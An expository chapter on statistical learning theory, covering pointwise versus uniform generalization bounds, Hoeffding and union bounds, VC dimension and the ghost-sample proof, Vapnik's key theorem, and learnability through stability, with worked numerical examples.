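# Pointwise and uniform generalization guarantees, and the role of the prior

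## Guarantees for one hypothesis, for a whole class, and for each hypothesis separately

A generalization guarantee is a mathematical bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data that trained it. Such bounds are the main product of statistical learning theory. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) traces the theory to 1971 work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A guarantee can cover one model that someone chose before looking at the data, a whole collection of models with a single bound, or a whole collection with a separate bound for each model, tighter for some than for others. Separate bounds require a rule for deciding which models get the tighter ones. The usual rule is a prior, a probability distribution over the models that is used to set the bounds and need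 not express anyone's beliefs.

Neural networks have made the choice between these guarantees pressing. Classical theory does not rule out that a network with far more adjustable parameters than training examples will memorize its data and learn nothing, yet such networks often predict well. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021), a doctoral thesis on this puzzle, starts from the same distinctions as this section, because reversing the order of "with high probability" and "for every model" can turn a true theorem into a false one.

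### Risk, empirical risk and the gap

Learning starts from a sample S of n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. In classification, an example is an input with its correct label, such as a medical record and a diagnosis. A hypothesis h is one candidate predictor, such as a network with particular weights, and the class H is the set of all candidates that training could return. A loss function scores a hypothesis on an example. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 if the hypothesis predicts the correct label and 1 otherwise. Every loss in this section lies between 0 and 1.

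Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, define the three quantities on which everything else rests:

- The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from D.
- The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss of h on the n examples in the sample.
- The generalization gap is the difference, gap(h) = R(h) − R̂(h).

The risk cannot be computed directly because D is unknown. But the risk equals the empirical risk plus the gap, and the empirical risk can be computed from the sample, so any upper bound on the gap gives a computable upper bound on the risk. A small gap does not imply a low risk. For example, a classifier that guesses labels by tossing a coin errs about half the time on both the sample and new data, so its gap is close to zero. The gap measures how well the empirical risk predicts performance on new data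 from the same distribution, so these theorems do not cover a diagnostic model that is moved to a hospital with different patients.

Because the sample is random, it can be misleading. For example, an unlucky draw might contain only easy cases. A guarantee can therefore hold only with some probability over the draw of the sample. By convention, δ is the tolerated probability of failure and 1 − δ is the confidence, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05.

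### One hypothesis, fixed before the data

Take a single hypothesis h and fix it before drawing the sample. Its losses on the n examples are then independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean R(h), and R̂(h) is their average. How far such an average strays from its mean is an old question in probability. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives the answer used throughout learning theory: for any t > 0,

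P[ gap(h) ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−2nt²).

To turn this into a guarantee, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap(h) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.039. At that confidence, a fixed classifier that errs on 10% of the sample has a true error rate of at most 13.9%.

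Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, interprets the inequality as a limit on underestimation. Except with probability δ, the empirical loss falls below the expected loss by no more than this amount. This one-sided form is the relevant one when the concern is that a model may be worse than its empirical loss suggests. Bounding the gap in both directions replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and raises the bound to 0.043.

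Halving the bound takes four times as much data. The bound is much less sensitive to δ, which enters only through a logarithm. Cutting the chance of failure from one in twenty to one in a million raises the bound from 0.039 to 0.083, a little more than double. This weak dependence on δ is what makes the union bound below useful.

The square-root bound is also loose for hypotheses that make very few errors. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says the gap shrinks like 1/√n when the empirical risk is large and like 1/n when it is very small. A fixed classifier with true error rate p gets all n examples right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples, its true error rate is below about 0.003 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.039 from the square-root bound.

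### Why the bound does not cover a trained model

None of this applies directly to the hypothesis that comes out of training, which we write as h_S because it depends on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality requires n independent losses whose common mean is the risk. The loss of h_S on each example depends on all the other examples, because they all helped to pick h_S. Its mean is also no longer the risk, because training favors hypotheses with low loss on these examples.

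Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give an example in which inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upward. Their classifier reproduces the labels of the training points and predicts +1 everywhere else, so it makes no error on the sample but is wrong on half of all new points. A slight change to the example raises the error rate on new points to 100%. For every finite set A of inputs, let h_A be the classifier that gives the correct label on A and the wrong label everywhere else, and let the class H contain all of these classifiers.

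Hoeffding's bound holds for each hypothesis h_A in the class, provided h_A is fixed before the sample is drawn. The finite set A has probability zero under a uniform distribution, so h_A is wrong on almost every new input and its risk is 1. A random sample misses A with probability 1, so the empirical risk is also 1 and the gap is zero.

If a learner sees the sample first and then chooses A to be the set of inputs in it, the resulting classifier, the memorizer, has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 1. Its gap is 1, the largest possible value, for every sample size.

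Nagarajan explains the failure by considering each hypothesis's set of bad samples, those on which its training score is a poor estimate of its performance on new data. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each set but doesn't identify the samples in it, so every sample could still be bad for the hypothesis that training picks from it. This happens with the memorizer. The bad samples for any one h_A have probability zero, but every sample is bad for some member of the class, and the learner picks that member each time.

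Testing on fresh data recovers the guarantee. If the learner sets aside 1,000 examples and never trains on them, the trained model is a fixed hypothesis with respect to those examples, and the figure of 0.039 applies. Nagarajan grants that no bound is tighter but objects that this one explains nothing, since it establishes that the model does well on unseen data from the fact that it did well on unseen data. Holding out data also uses up labeled examples that could have gone into training. In its simulations, *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) instead applies Hoeffding's formula to classifiers on their own training data, but only as a diagnostic, and checks empirically how often the resulting bound holds.

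### Four statements and their order

Each ticket in a lottery will very probably lose, but it does not follow that all of them will probably lose. Likewise, a guarantee that puts "for every hypothesis" before "with probability at least 1 − δ" covers each hypothesis separately, and only the reverse order covers all of them at once. The table gives four guarantees for one data distribution D, where ε is a number that may depend on n and δ.

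| Guarantee | Written out | In the memorizer's class |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed-hypothesis bound | For every h in H: with probability at least 1 − δ, gap(h) ≤ ε | True even with ε = 0 |
| (b) Uniform bound | With probability at least 1 − δ: for every h in H, gap(h) ≤ ε | False for every ε below 1 |
| (c) Hypothesis-dependent bound | With probability at least 1 − δ: for every h in H, gap(h) ≤ ε(h) | True only if ε(h) is almost always 1 or more at the memorizer's output |
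| (d) Algorithm-specific bound | With probability at least 1 − δ: gap(h_S) ≤ ε | False for the memorizer for every ε below 1 |

For a given ε, a uniform bound is the strongest of these guarantees and implies all the others. If every gap is below ε at once, then so is the gap of any fixed hypothesis, which gives the fixed-hypothesis bound. Setting ε(h) equal to ε for every h gives a hypothesis-dependent bound. The gap of h_S is also below ε, because h_S belongs to H whatever the sample. This is Nagarajan's entire proof that uniform convergence covers trained models. Sterkenburg borrows the phrase "what you see is what you get" to describe samples on which a uniform bound holds.

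A hypothesis-dependent bound also covers whichever hypothesis h_S training returns, with the value ε(h_S). This value varies with the sample, but the user can calculate it after training if ε(h) is computable. Taking the largest ε(h) in the class gives a uniform bound, but that bound may be too large to be informative.

Without further assumptions, a bound for a fixed hypothesis does not imply the other kinds of guarantee, as the memorizer shows. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) calls this fixed-hypothesis property "hypothesis-wise convergence" and treats it as insufficient for learning in its formal development. An algorithm-specific bound also does not extend to the rest of the class. For example, Hoeffding's inequality applies to an algorithm that ignores the sample and always returns the same h_A, even when the class containing h_A has no useful uniform bound.

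Requiring the algorithm-specific bound to hold for every algorithm that ignores the data gives the fixed-hypothesis bound. Requiring it to hold for every algorithm, with the same ε, gives the uniform bound, because one of those algorithms is an adversary that searches the class for a hypothesis whose gap exceeds ε and returns it whenever there is one.

A guarantee for the whole class must hold even for an algorithm that searches for the hypothesis with the largest generalization gap, which real training procedures do not do. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues object that such guarantees can be too restrictive, because a complex class may still contain hypotheses that generalize well. They turn to algorithm-specific arguments. Some of these rely on stability, the property that similar samples lead the algorithm to similar hypotheses, and others measure how much information the output carries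 about the sample. However, an algorithm-specific bound no longer applies when the algorithm changes. A hypothesis-dependent bound still holds for every algorithm, including an adversarial one, but it can be large for the hypotheses an adversary would choose and small for those that ordinary training tends to find.

For example, Nagarajan quotes a bound for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, in which ε(h) is very roughly proportional to the length of the classifier's weight vector divided by √n and does not depend on the number of weights. If one classifier's weight vector is ten times as long as that of another in the same class, its ε(h) is also ten times as large.

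Under a uniform bound, ε is the same for all hypotheses, so the one with the lowest empirical risk also has the lowest guaranteed risk. Sterkenburg uses this to motivate empirical risk minimization, the method of picking the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample. When ε(h) varies, the hypothesis with the smallest sum R̂(h) + ε(h) has the lowest guaranteed risk, even if it makes a few more training errors than another.

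### From one hypothesis to finitely many

For a finite class, a short argument turns the fixed-hypothesis bound into a uniform one. Suppose H contains M hypotheses. For each of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its gap exceeds ε to exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the probability that some hypothesis in H has a gap above ε is at most M·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

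gap(h) ≤ √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ).

With a million hypotheses, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln(M/δ) is about 16.8 and the bound is about 0.092, only 2.4 times the bound for a single hypothesis. In effect, each hypothesis must now meet its own bound with a failure probability of 0.05 divided by a million, and, as seen above, reducing the failure probability increases the bound only slowly. The 0.05 can also be divided unequally among the hypotheses, which gives a bound that depends on the hypothesis.

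The constants differ between texts. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf bound the gap in both directions, which doubles the sum and gives 0.094. The version that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues quote gives 0.187 for the same case. Both are correct, since an upper bound may be loose, but a factor of two matters when certifying an actual model.

The same formula applies to model selection. Suppose a team trains 100 networks and keeps the one with the best score on 1,000 held-out examples. The 0.039 bound no longer applies to the chosen network, because the choice depended on those examples. The union bound with M = 100 gives 0.062, which does apply because all 100 networks were fixed before the team looked at the held-out scores.

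The union bound can be very loose when hypotheses share most of their bad samples. If a million fair coins are each tossed 20 times, the chance that a given coin comes up heads every time is about one in 1.05 million, and the union bound puts the chance that at least one coin does so at no more than about 95%. For independent coins the true chance is about 61%, so the bound is fairly close. If the million sequences were all records of the same 20 tosses, the true chance would be about one in 1.05 million and the bound would be almost worthless. Hypotheses in a large class are often more like these duplicate records. Two networks whose weights differ only in the last decimal place agree on nearly every input and share nearly all their bad samples, but the union bound still adds their failure probabilities in full.

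This overcounting makes the bound useless for models with many parameters unless the sample is very large. A computer stores each parameter with finite precision, so any class of such models is finite, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that the finite-class bound applies to it. With 64 bits per parameter, a class with d parameters has at most 2 to the power 64d members, and ln M is about 44 times d. At 1,000 examples, the bound exceeds 1 once the model has 46 parameters, and it is then vacuous because no loss between 0 and 1 could violate it. For a network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, the bound stays vacuous until the sample exceeds about 22 million examples. Sharper methods replace the count M with a measure that ignores near-duplicates, such as the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can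 label in every possible way.

### Three meanings of "pointwise"

Papers use "pointwise" for more than one of these guarantees. In analysis, a sequence of functions converges pointwise if it converges at each point separately, perhaps at different rates, and uniformly if a single rate holds for all points. The fixed-hypothesis sense applies the pointwise definition with hypotheses as the points, so the empirical risk approaches the risk for each h separately. *A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models* (2023) follows this usage. In its argument, convergence holds at each fixed parameter, but uniform convergence also requires a bound on the size of the parameters.

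Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, mean something much stronger, the hypothesis-dependent bound. Their target is an inequality that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all hypotheses f at once,

gap(f) ≤ C·√( (d(f) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a constant and d(f) is a complexity that belongs to f alone. They set this against the uniform-convergence tradition, which looks for one worst-case number for the class. Nagarajan files the same form of statement under uniform convergence, as a more general version of it. The disagreement is over names. Both have "for every hypothesis" inside the probability, which is why both cover trained models, and a pointwise bound in the sense of *A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models* does not.

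In the remaining sense, "pointwise" and "uniform" refer to distributions rather than hypotheses. Hoeffding's bound and the union bound are uniform in this sense because they are the same for every distribution D. Many results in learning theory are also uniform over distributions, and Sterkenburg's definition of uniform convergence requires it, while Nagarajan keeps D fixed and calls uniformity over distributions an orthogonal matter. A pointwise guarantee also holds for every distribution, but at a rate that depends on the distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) calls such guarantees universal and shows that a problem can be learnable at an exponential rate in this sense but not learnable in the PAC sense, which requires one rate for all distributions.

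*Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) describes universal rates as holding "pointwise in the distribution". The paper studies regression with squared loss over a finite list of M functions and measures excess risk, which is the learned predictor's risk minus that of the best function on the list. For any fixed distribution and list, empirical risk minimization has zero excess risk except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in the sample size n. But under the worst distribution for each n, its expected excess risk shrinks no faster than √(ln M / n). Both results hold because the worst distribution changes with n. As n grows, two functions must have closer risks for empirical risk minimization to still often pick the worse one.

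*Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (Kleinberg, Tan and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that wants to know the probabilities of several items but can only query fixed subsets. Each query returns one item from the chosen subset, in proportion to its probability. Suppose there are three items, all with positive probability, and the learner may query {1, 2} or {2, 3}. Given enough queries, it can estimate the ratio of item 1 to item 2 and of item 2 to item 3, and combine them to recover the whole distribution. But if item 2 is very rare, the learner may wait a very long time before seeing it, so no single number of queries suffices for all distributions. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "pointwise consistency" for this weaker guarantee, in which the number of queries needed may depend on the distribution. In their setting, if the learner knows which items have positive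 probability, pointwise consistency requires only that chains of shared subsets connect the items, whereas PAC learning requires every pair of items to appear together in some subset.

From here on, "pointwise" means hypothesis-dependent. With high probability, a pointwise guarantee holds for all hypotheses simultaneously and gives each one its own bound. Guarantees whose rate of convergence depends on the distribution keep the name "universal".

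## When uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for learning

The law of large numbers guarantees that the empirical risk of any hypothesis fixed in advance approaches its risk as the sample grows. It does not guarantee this for a hypothesis that a learner picks using the sample, though some distinguished Soviet scientists in the 1960s thought it did. *Alexey Chervonenkis’s Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) recounts an argument in Moscow in the summer of 1965 between Alexey Chervonenkis, who was developing the theory with Vladimir Vapnik, and Yakov Khurgin, a professor. Khurgin held that a probabilistic statement true of all decision rules must be true of the chosen one. Chervonenkis replied that a person met at random in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis, but a person met in a venereal clinic is much more likely to have it, and that looking for the best rule is like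 a trip to the clinic. Khurgin then complained that the two younger men were demanding uniform convergence. Chervonenkis agreed, and they kept the term.

For a class H and a distribution D, uniform convergence means that for every ε > 0,

P[ sup |gap(h)| > ε ] → 0 as n → ∞,

where the supremum, sup, is the least upper bound over all h in H. In other words, the uniform bound of the previous section holds with an ε as small as one likes, once the sample is large enough. Finite classes always have this property, by the union bound. Infinite classes may or may not.

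### From finitely many thresholds to all of them

Glivenko and Cantelli proved the oldest result of this kind in 1933. For a sample of n numbers from an unknown distribution on the real line, let F(a) be the probability that a new number is at most a, and let Fₙ(a) be the fraction of the sample that is at most a. The law of large numbers gives Fₙ(a) → F(a) at each threshold a separately. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem shows that, with probability one, the largest difference between Fₙ and F over all thresholds goes to zero. If the correct label is always −1 and the classifier h_a predicts +1 up to a and −1 beyond it, then F(a) is the risk of h_a and Fₙ(a) is its empirical risk, so the theorem gives uniform convergence for these classifiers.

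The proof is short when F is continuous. Choose a whole number k and thresholds a₁ < … < a₍ₖ₋₁₎ that cut the line into k pieces of probability 1/k each. Let Δ be the largest difference between Fₙ and F at these k − 1 thresholds. Since there are finitely many thresholds, Δ goes to zero by the ordinary law of large numbers.

Now take any other threshold a, and let b and c be the chosen thresholds just below and just above it. (At the two ends of the line, use −∞ and +∞, where Fₙ and F agree exactly.) Neither function ever decreases, so

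Fₙ(a) ≤ Fₙ(c) ≤ F(c) + Δ = F(b) + 1/k + Δ ≤ F(a) + 1/k + Δ.

The same reasoning with b in place of c gives Fₙ(a) ≥ F(a) − 1/k − Δ. Fₙ and F therefore differ by at most Δ + 1/k at every threshold. Δ vanishes as n grows, and k can be arbitrarily large. If F has jumps, the proof must also track the fraction of the sample strictly below each chosen threshold, but nothing else changes.

With 1,000 examples, 95% confidence and k = 100, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give Δ ≤ 0.064, so the bound for all thresholds at once is 0.074. The two-sided bound for a single threshold is 0.043. A later inequality by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, with the sharp constant found by Massart, gives 0.043 for all thresholds at once, the same as for a single threshold.

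This argument relies on monotonicity, which lets a finite set of thresholds bracket all the others. Other classes lack this structure. One example is the class of all open sets, under the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. If we surround each of the n sample points with an open interval of length 0.01/n, the union is an open set that contains the entire sample but has probability at most 0.01. Such a set exists for every sample of every size, so the frequencies of open sets do not converge uniformly to their probabilities.

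### Counting patterns

In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) replaced monotonicity with a count defined for any class of events. Their results apply to classifiers under the 0–1 loss when the event for each classifier h is that h makes an error. The probability of this event is the risk of h, and its relative frequency is the empirical risk.

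The growth function m(n) is the largest number of different labelings that classifiers in H can produce on a single set of n inputs. For threshold classifiers on a line, m(n) = n + 1, because a threshold can cut n distinct points in n + 1 places. For the open sets, m(n) = 2ⁿ, the largest possible value. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that, for any H, m(n) either equals 2ⁿ for every n or is at most a polynomial in n.

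The VC dimension d is the largest n for which m(n) = 2ⁿ. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, so d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The thresholds have d = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but cannot put the right-hand of two points below the threshold and the left-hand one above it. Linear classifiers on p numerical features have d = p + 1. By Sauer's lemma, the polynomial bound on m(n) is the number of subsets of n points with d or fewer members. For d = 1 that is n + 1, which the thresholds attain.

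The growth function counts labelings of the worst possible inputs, whereas uniform convergence for a given distribution depends on the typical count. Let N be the number of labelings that the class produces on a random sample of n inputs, and define the entropy H(n) as the expected value of log₂ N. As n grows, the entropy per example, H(n)/n, tends to a limit c between 0 and 1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that uniform convergence holds for that distribution if and only if c = 0.

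For thresholds and 1,000 examples, the entropy is at most log₂ 1,001 bits, or about 0.01 bits per example, and the entropy per example goes to zero as n grows. The memorizer's class from the previous section produces all 2ⁿ labelings of almost every sample from the uniform distribution, so its entropy is one bit per example. If the distribution instead puts all its probability on ten inputs, the same class can produce at most 2¹⁰ labelings, however large the sample is. The entropy per example is then at most 10/n, and uniform convergence holds. Whether a class is too large for uniform convergence therefore depends on the distribution.

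According to Gammerman and Vovk, Chervonenkis later showed that when c is positive, some set of inputs has probability c and the class shatters almost every finite sequence of points from that set. If c = 0.2, for example, the class can fit any labels on a fifth of the inputs, and uniform convergence fails whatever the class does on the rest. Michel Talagrand had earlier proved that some set of positive probability has this property.

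A learner who does not know the distribution needs a condition that covers all of them. The probability of a gap above ε goes to zero at a rate that is the same for every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Vapnik (1999) points out in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* that under the entropy condition alone, the risk of the hypothesis with the fewest training errors can approach the best risk arbitrarily slowly, but a finite VC dimension rules this out.

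### The ghost sample

Proving that a small growth function is enough requires reducing infinitely many hypotheses to finitely many. On the n training inputs, the class produces at most m(n) labelings, so only finitely many empirical risks are possible. The same argument doesn't limit the number of possible risks, because two classifiers that agree on the whole sample can differ elsewhere and so have different risks.

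The solution is to replace the risk with something that also depends on finitely many points. Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, the ghost sample, and let R̂′(h) be the average loss of h on it. Nobody has to collect these data, since they appear only in the proof. Suppose that on the real sample some hypothesis has a gap larger than ε in either direction. Pick one such hypothesis. The ghost sample played no part in the choice, so for the ghost sample this is a fixed hypothesis, and Chebyshev's inequality puts R̂′(h) within ε/2 of R(h) with probability at least one half, provided n ≥ 2/ε². When that happens, R̂(h) and R̂′(h) differ by more than ε/2. It follows that

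P[ sup |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2 · P[ sup |R̂(h) − R̂′(h)| > ε/2 ].

The right-hand side involves only 2n examples, on which the class has at most m(2n) distinct patterns of errors. Hold these 2n examples fixed and shuffle them. Because all of them came independently from one distribution, every way of dividing them into a real half and a ghost half is equally likely. For one fixed pattern of errors, the proportion of errors in the two halves differs by more than ε/2 in only a small share of the divisions, at most 2·exp(−ε²n/8). The union bound over the patterns then gives

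P[ sup |gap(h)| > ε ] ≤ 4 · m(2n) · exp(−ε²n/8).

If m is a polynomial, the exponential eventually outweighs it and the probability goes to zero, but if m(2n) = 2²ⁿ, the bound is useless. The proof also requires measurability. Gammerman and Vovk note that the largest difference between the two halves must be measurable, and that the introduction to the 1971 paper requires this only of the largest gap, which is not sufficient. The 1971 paper adds the needed assumption when it introduces the two halves.

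For thresholds, m(2n) = 2n + 1. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the inequality bounds every gap by 0.31, about seven times the sharp value of 0.043. A linear classifier on ten features has VC dimension 11, and it takes about 100,000 examples to bring the bound down to 0.1. Much of this looseness comes from the constants, which later work improved. The rest arises because the argument describes the class only by a count and uses no information about the distribution.

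The entropy version of the proof replaces m(2n) with the typical number of patterns. The proof of the converse, that positive entropy per example prevents uniform convergence, uses the same double sample. If the class produces exponentially many patterns on 2n points, it must shatter some fixed fraction of them. For most divisions into halves, some event in the class then contains all the shattered points in the first half and none of those in the second, and its frequencies in the two halves differ by an amount that does not shrink as n grows.

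### Learnability in binary classification

Uniform convergence concerns gaps, but a learner wants a low risk. The link is a three-term sum. Let h_S minimize the empirical risk and let h* be the hypothesis in the class with the lowest risk. Then

R(h_S) − R(h*) = [R(h_S) − R̂(h_S)] + [R̂(h_S) − R̂(h*)] + [R̂(h*) − R(h*)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because h_S has the lowest empirical risk. If every gap is at most ε in both directions, the other two brackets add at most 2ε. The risk of the hypothesis chosen by empirical risk minimization is therefore within 2ε of the lowest risk in the class.

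A class is learnable in the PAC sense if some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk in the class, at one rate for all distributions. A finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, which implies learnability. In binary classification, learnability also implies uniform convergence, because no algorithm can learn a class with infinite VC dimension. For any n, such a class shatters some set of 2n points. Let the distribution be uniform on those points, with labels chosen by fair coin tosses. A sample of n examples leaves at least n of the points unseen, and any algorithm mislabels half of these on average. Its expected risk is therefore at least 1/4 on average over the labelings, so it must be at least 1/4 for some labeling, even though a hypothesis in the class has zero risk.

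Finite VC dimension, uniform convergence, success of empirical risk minimization and learnability are thus equivalent. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) describes a parallel equivalence for regression with squared loss, with the fat-shattering dimension in place of the VC dimension. The equivalence depends on requiring one rate for all distributions. The hard distribution in the argument above changes with n, and some classes of infinite VC dimension are still learnable if the rate can depend on the target.

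Learnability also means only that the algorithm does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, and that hypothesis may be poor. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example using functions on the integers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a class of 361 functions, as do the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. A learner who fixes either class in advance gets the same finite-class bound on the gap. Suppose the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Each class contains a function that fits them perfectly, but the line predicts f(0) = 0 and the cubic predicts f(0) = 9. Ebtekar and colleagues constructed the cubic class to fit these points, but the bound depends on the class only through its size. Uniform convergence protects against overfitting but doesn't help the learner choose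 a class that contains a good hypothesis.

### The one-sided theorem

The three-term sum uses less than full uniform convergence. The last bracket concerns h*, which does not depend on the sample, so it goes to zero by the ordinary law of large numbers. Only the first bracket needs a guarantee for the whole class, and only in one direction. One-sided uniform convergence means that sup (R(h) − R̂(h)) goes to zero in probability. This rules out hypotheses that look much better on the sample than they are, but not ones that look much worse.

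One-sided uniform convergence can hold when two-sided uniform convergence fails. Suppose each hypothesis is a finite set of points between 0 and 1, with a loss of 1 when a point falls in the set and 0 otherwise. Under the uniform distribution, every hypothesis has a risk of zero, so no empirical risk can be below the risk, and one-sided convergence holds. But the set consisting of the sample points has an empirical risk of 1, so two-sided convergence fails.

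The one-sided condition is not necessary for empirical risk minimization to succeed under a given distribution. Every classifier in the memorizer's class has a risk of 1, so whatever the learner picks is as good as the best, yet the gap is 1. Vapnik's definition of consistency excludes this example by also requiring the empirical risk of the chosen hypothesis to converge to the lowest risk in the class. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* states without qualification that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient, which is false when applied to a single distribution.

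A different example still works under the stricter definition. Suppose h_A in the memorizer's class instead has a loss of 0.5 where it is right and 1 where it is wrong, and the class also contains a hypothesis g with a loss of 0.25 on every example. Empirical risk minimization then always picks g, which is the best choice and has an empirical risk equal to its risk. But the memorizer still has a gap of 0.5 on every sample. Adding a hypothesis that beats all others on every example makes any class consistent, whatever else the class contains.

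Vapnik excluded such trivial cases by requiring convergence even when the low-risk hypotheses are removed. Empirical risk minimization is nontrivially, or strictly, consistent if, for every number c, the lowest empirical risk among the hypotheses with risk at least c converges to the lowest risk among them. In the example, setting c = 0.5 removes g. The remaining hypotheses all have risk 1, but the lowest empirical risk among them is 0.5 on every sample, so the condition fails. In 1989 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that for bounded losses, nontrivial consistency under a given distribution is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence.

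One-sided uniform convergence implies nontrivial consistency. If no risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than ε, then whichever hypotheses are removed, the minimum empirical risk of the rest is at most ε below their minimum risk. The law of large numbers, applied to one nearly best remaining hypothesis, keeps the minimum empirical risk from being too high. The converse can be proved, as in the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, by dividing the range of possible risks into finitely many levels spaced ε apart. By nontrivial consistency, with high probability, every hypothesis with risk at least c has an empirical risk of at least c − ε, simultaneously for all levels c. For any hypothesis h, let c be the highest level that does not exceed R(h). Then R̂(h) ≥ c − ε and R(h) < c + ε, so R(h) − R̂(h) < 2ε.

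Vapnik calls this the key theorem of learning theory and concludes that any analysis of empirical risk minimization must be a "worst case analysis". The proof is short, which is a reason for some caution about that conclusion. The definition of consistency requires correct minima at every level of risk, and this comes close to requiring that no hypothesis with high risk has low empirical risk, which is one-sided uniform convergence itself. How much the theorem establishes about learning depends on whether this definition excludes only trivial cases.

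### Learning without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that it excludes more. They used a problem from outside classification, in a setting where the loss can be any bounded function of a hypothesis and an example. The task is to find the center of a distribution of points when some coordinates are missing. A hypothesis h is a vector of length at most 1 with infinitely many coordinates. An example consists of a point x and a mask that marks each coordinate as observed or missing, and the loss is the distance between h and x over the observed coordinates only. This loss is convex in h, meaning the loss at a point between two hypotheses is never above the straight line joining their losses.

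Let x always be the zero vector, and let a fair coin decide for each coordinate whether the example includes it. The best hypothesis is the zero vector, with a risk of 0. A given coordinate is missing from all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate j is almost surely missing from all of them. (With 20 examples, about a million coordinates are enough to make this more likely than not.) The vector e_j, which is 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere, then has an empirical risk of 0, but its risk is 1/2 because a new example includes coordinate j half the time. So for every n the largest gap between risk and empirical risk is at least 1/2, and empirical risk minimization may return e_j. Adding a small term to the loss, with a weight of 0.01, makes the empirical minimizer unique and forces that minimizer's risk to be at least 1/2, while the risk of the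 zero vector is 0.01.

The problem is nevertheless learnable. Instead of the empirical risk alone, minimize

R̂(h) + (λ/2)·‖h‖²,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and λ is a small positive number. The penalty makes the minimizer stable. Moving a distance t away from the minimizer raises the objective by at least (λ/2)t². Replacing one of the n examples can change the comparison between two hypotheses a distance t apart by at most 2Lt/n, where L limits how fast the loss changes as h moves. Hence the replacement moves the minimizer by at most 4L/(λn), and changes its loss on any example by at most 4L²/(λn). A hypothesis that barely depends on any single training example must do about as well on new examples as on those in the sample. The penalty itself costs at most λ/2, so choosing λ proportional to 1/√n makes both costs shrink at the rate 1/√n. For the original loss, the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz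 and colleagues puts the learned hypothesis within about 0.057 of the best risk with 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, whatever the distribution and despite the infinitely many coordinates.

Uniform convergence fails even among very short vectors, because a vector of length t along the unobserved coordinate has a gap of t/2 for every sample size, with or without the penalty. The usual explanation of such penalties, that they confine the learner to a smaller class in which uniform convergence holds, therefore does not apply here. A fixed limit on length would not solve the problem either, because the limit has to shrink toward 0 if x is always zero and grow toward 1 if x is always the first unit vector.

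If the penalty is part of the loss and λ stays fixed, plain empirical risk minimization succeeds even though uniform convergence still fails. This does not contradict the 1989 theorem, because the success is not strict. With λ = 1/2, the vector of length 0.8 along the unobserved coordinate has a risk of 0.56 and an empirical risk of 0.16. The lowest empirical risk among hypotheses with risk at least 0.4 is therefore at most 0.16, however large the sample. The theorem is correct, but its definition of "nontrivial" excludes problems like this one, where no hypothesis beats all others on every example and, if the center is unknown, there is something to learn.

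In place of uniform convergence, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues characterize learnability by stability. A problem is learnable if and only if some algorithm has both of these properties:

- As n grows, its empirical risk approaches the lowest in the class, for every distribution.
- If one training example is replaced, the resulting change in its loss on any example, averaged over which training example it was, goes to zero as n grows.

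Stability is sufficient for learning because a training example and its replacement come from the same distribution. The expected gap between risk and empirical risk therefore equals the average change in the loss on a training example when that example is replaced. If this change is small, so is the expected gap, and a learning rule with nearly minimal empirical risk also has nearly minimal risk.

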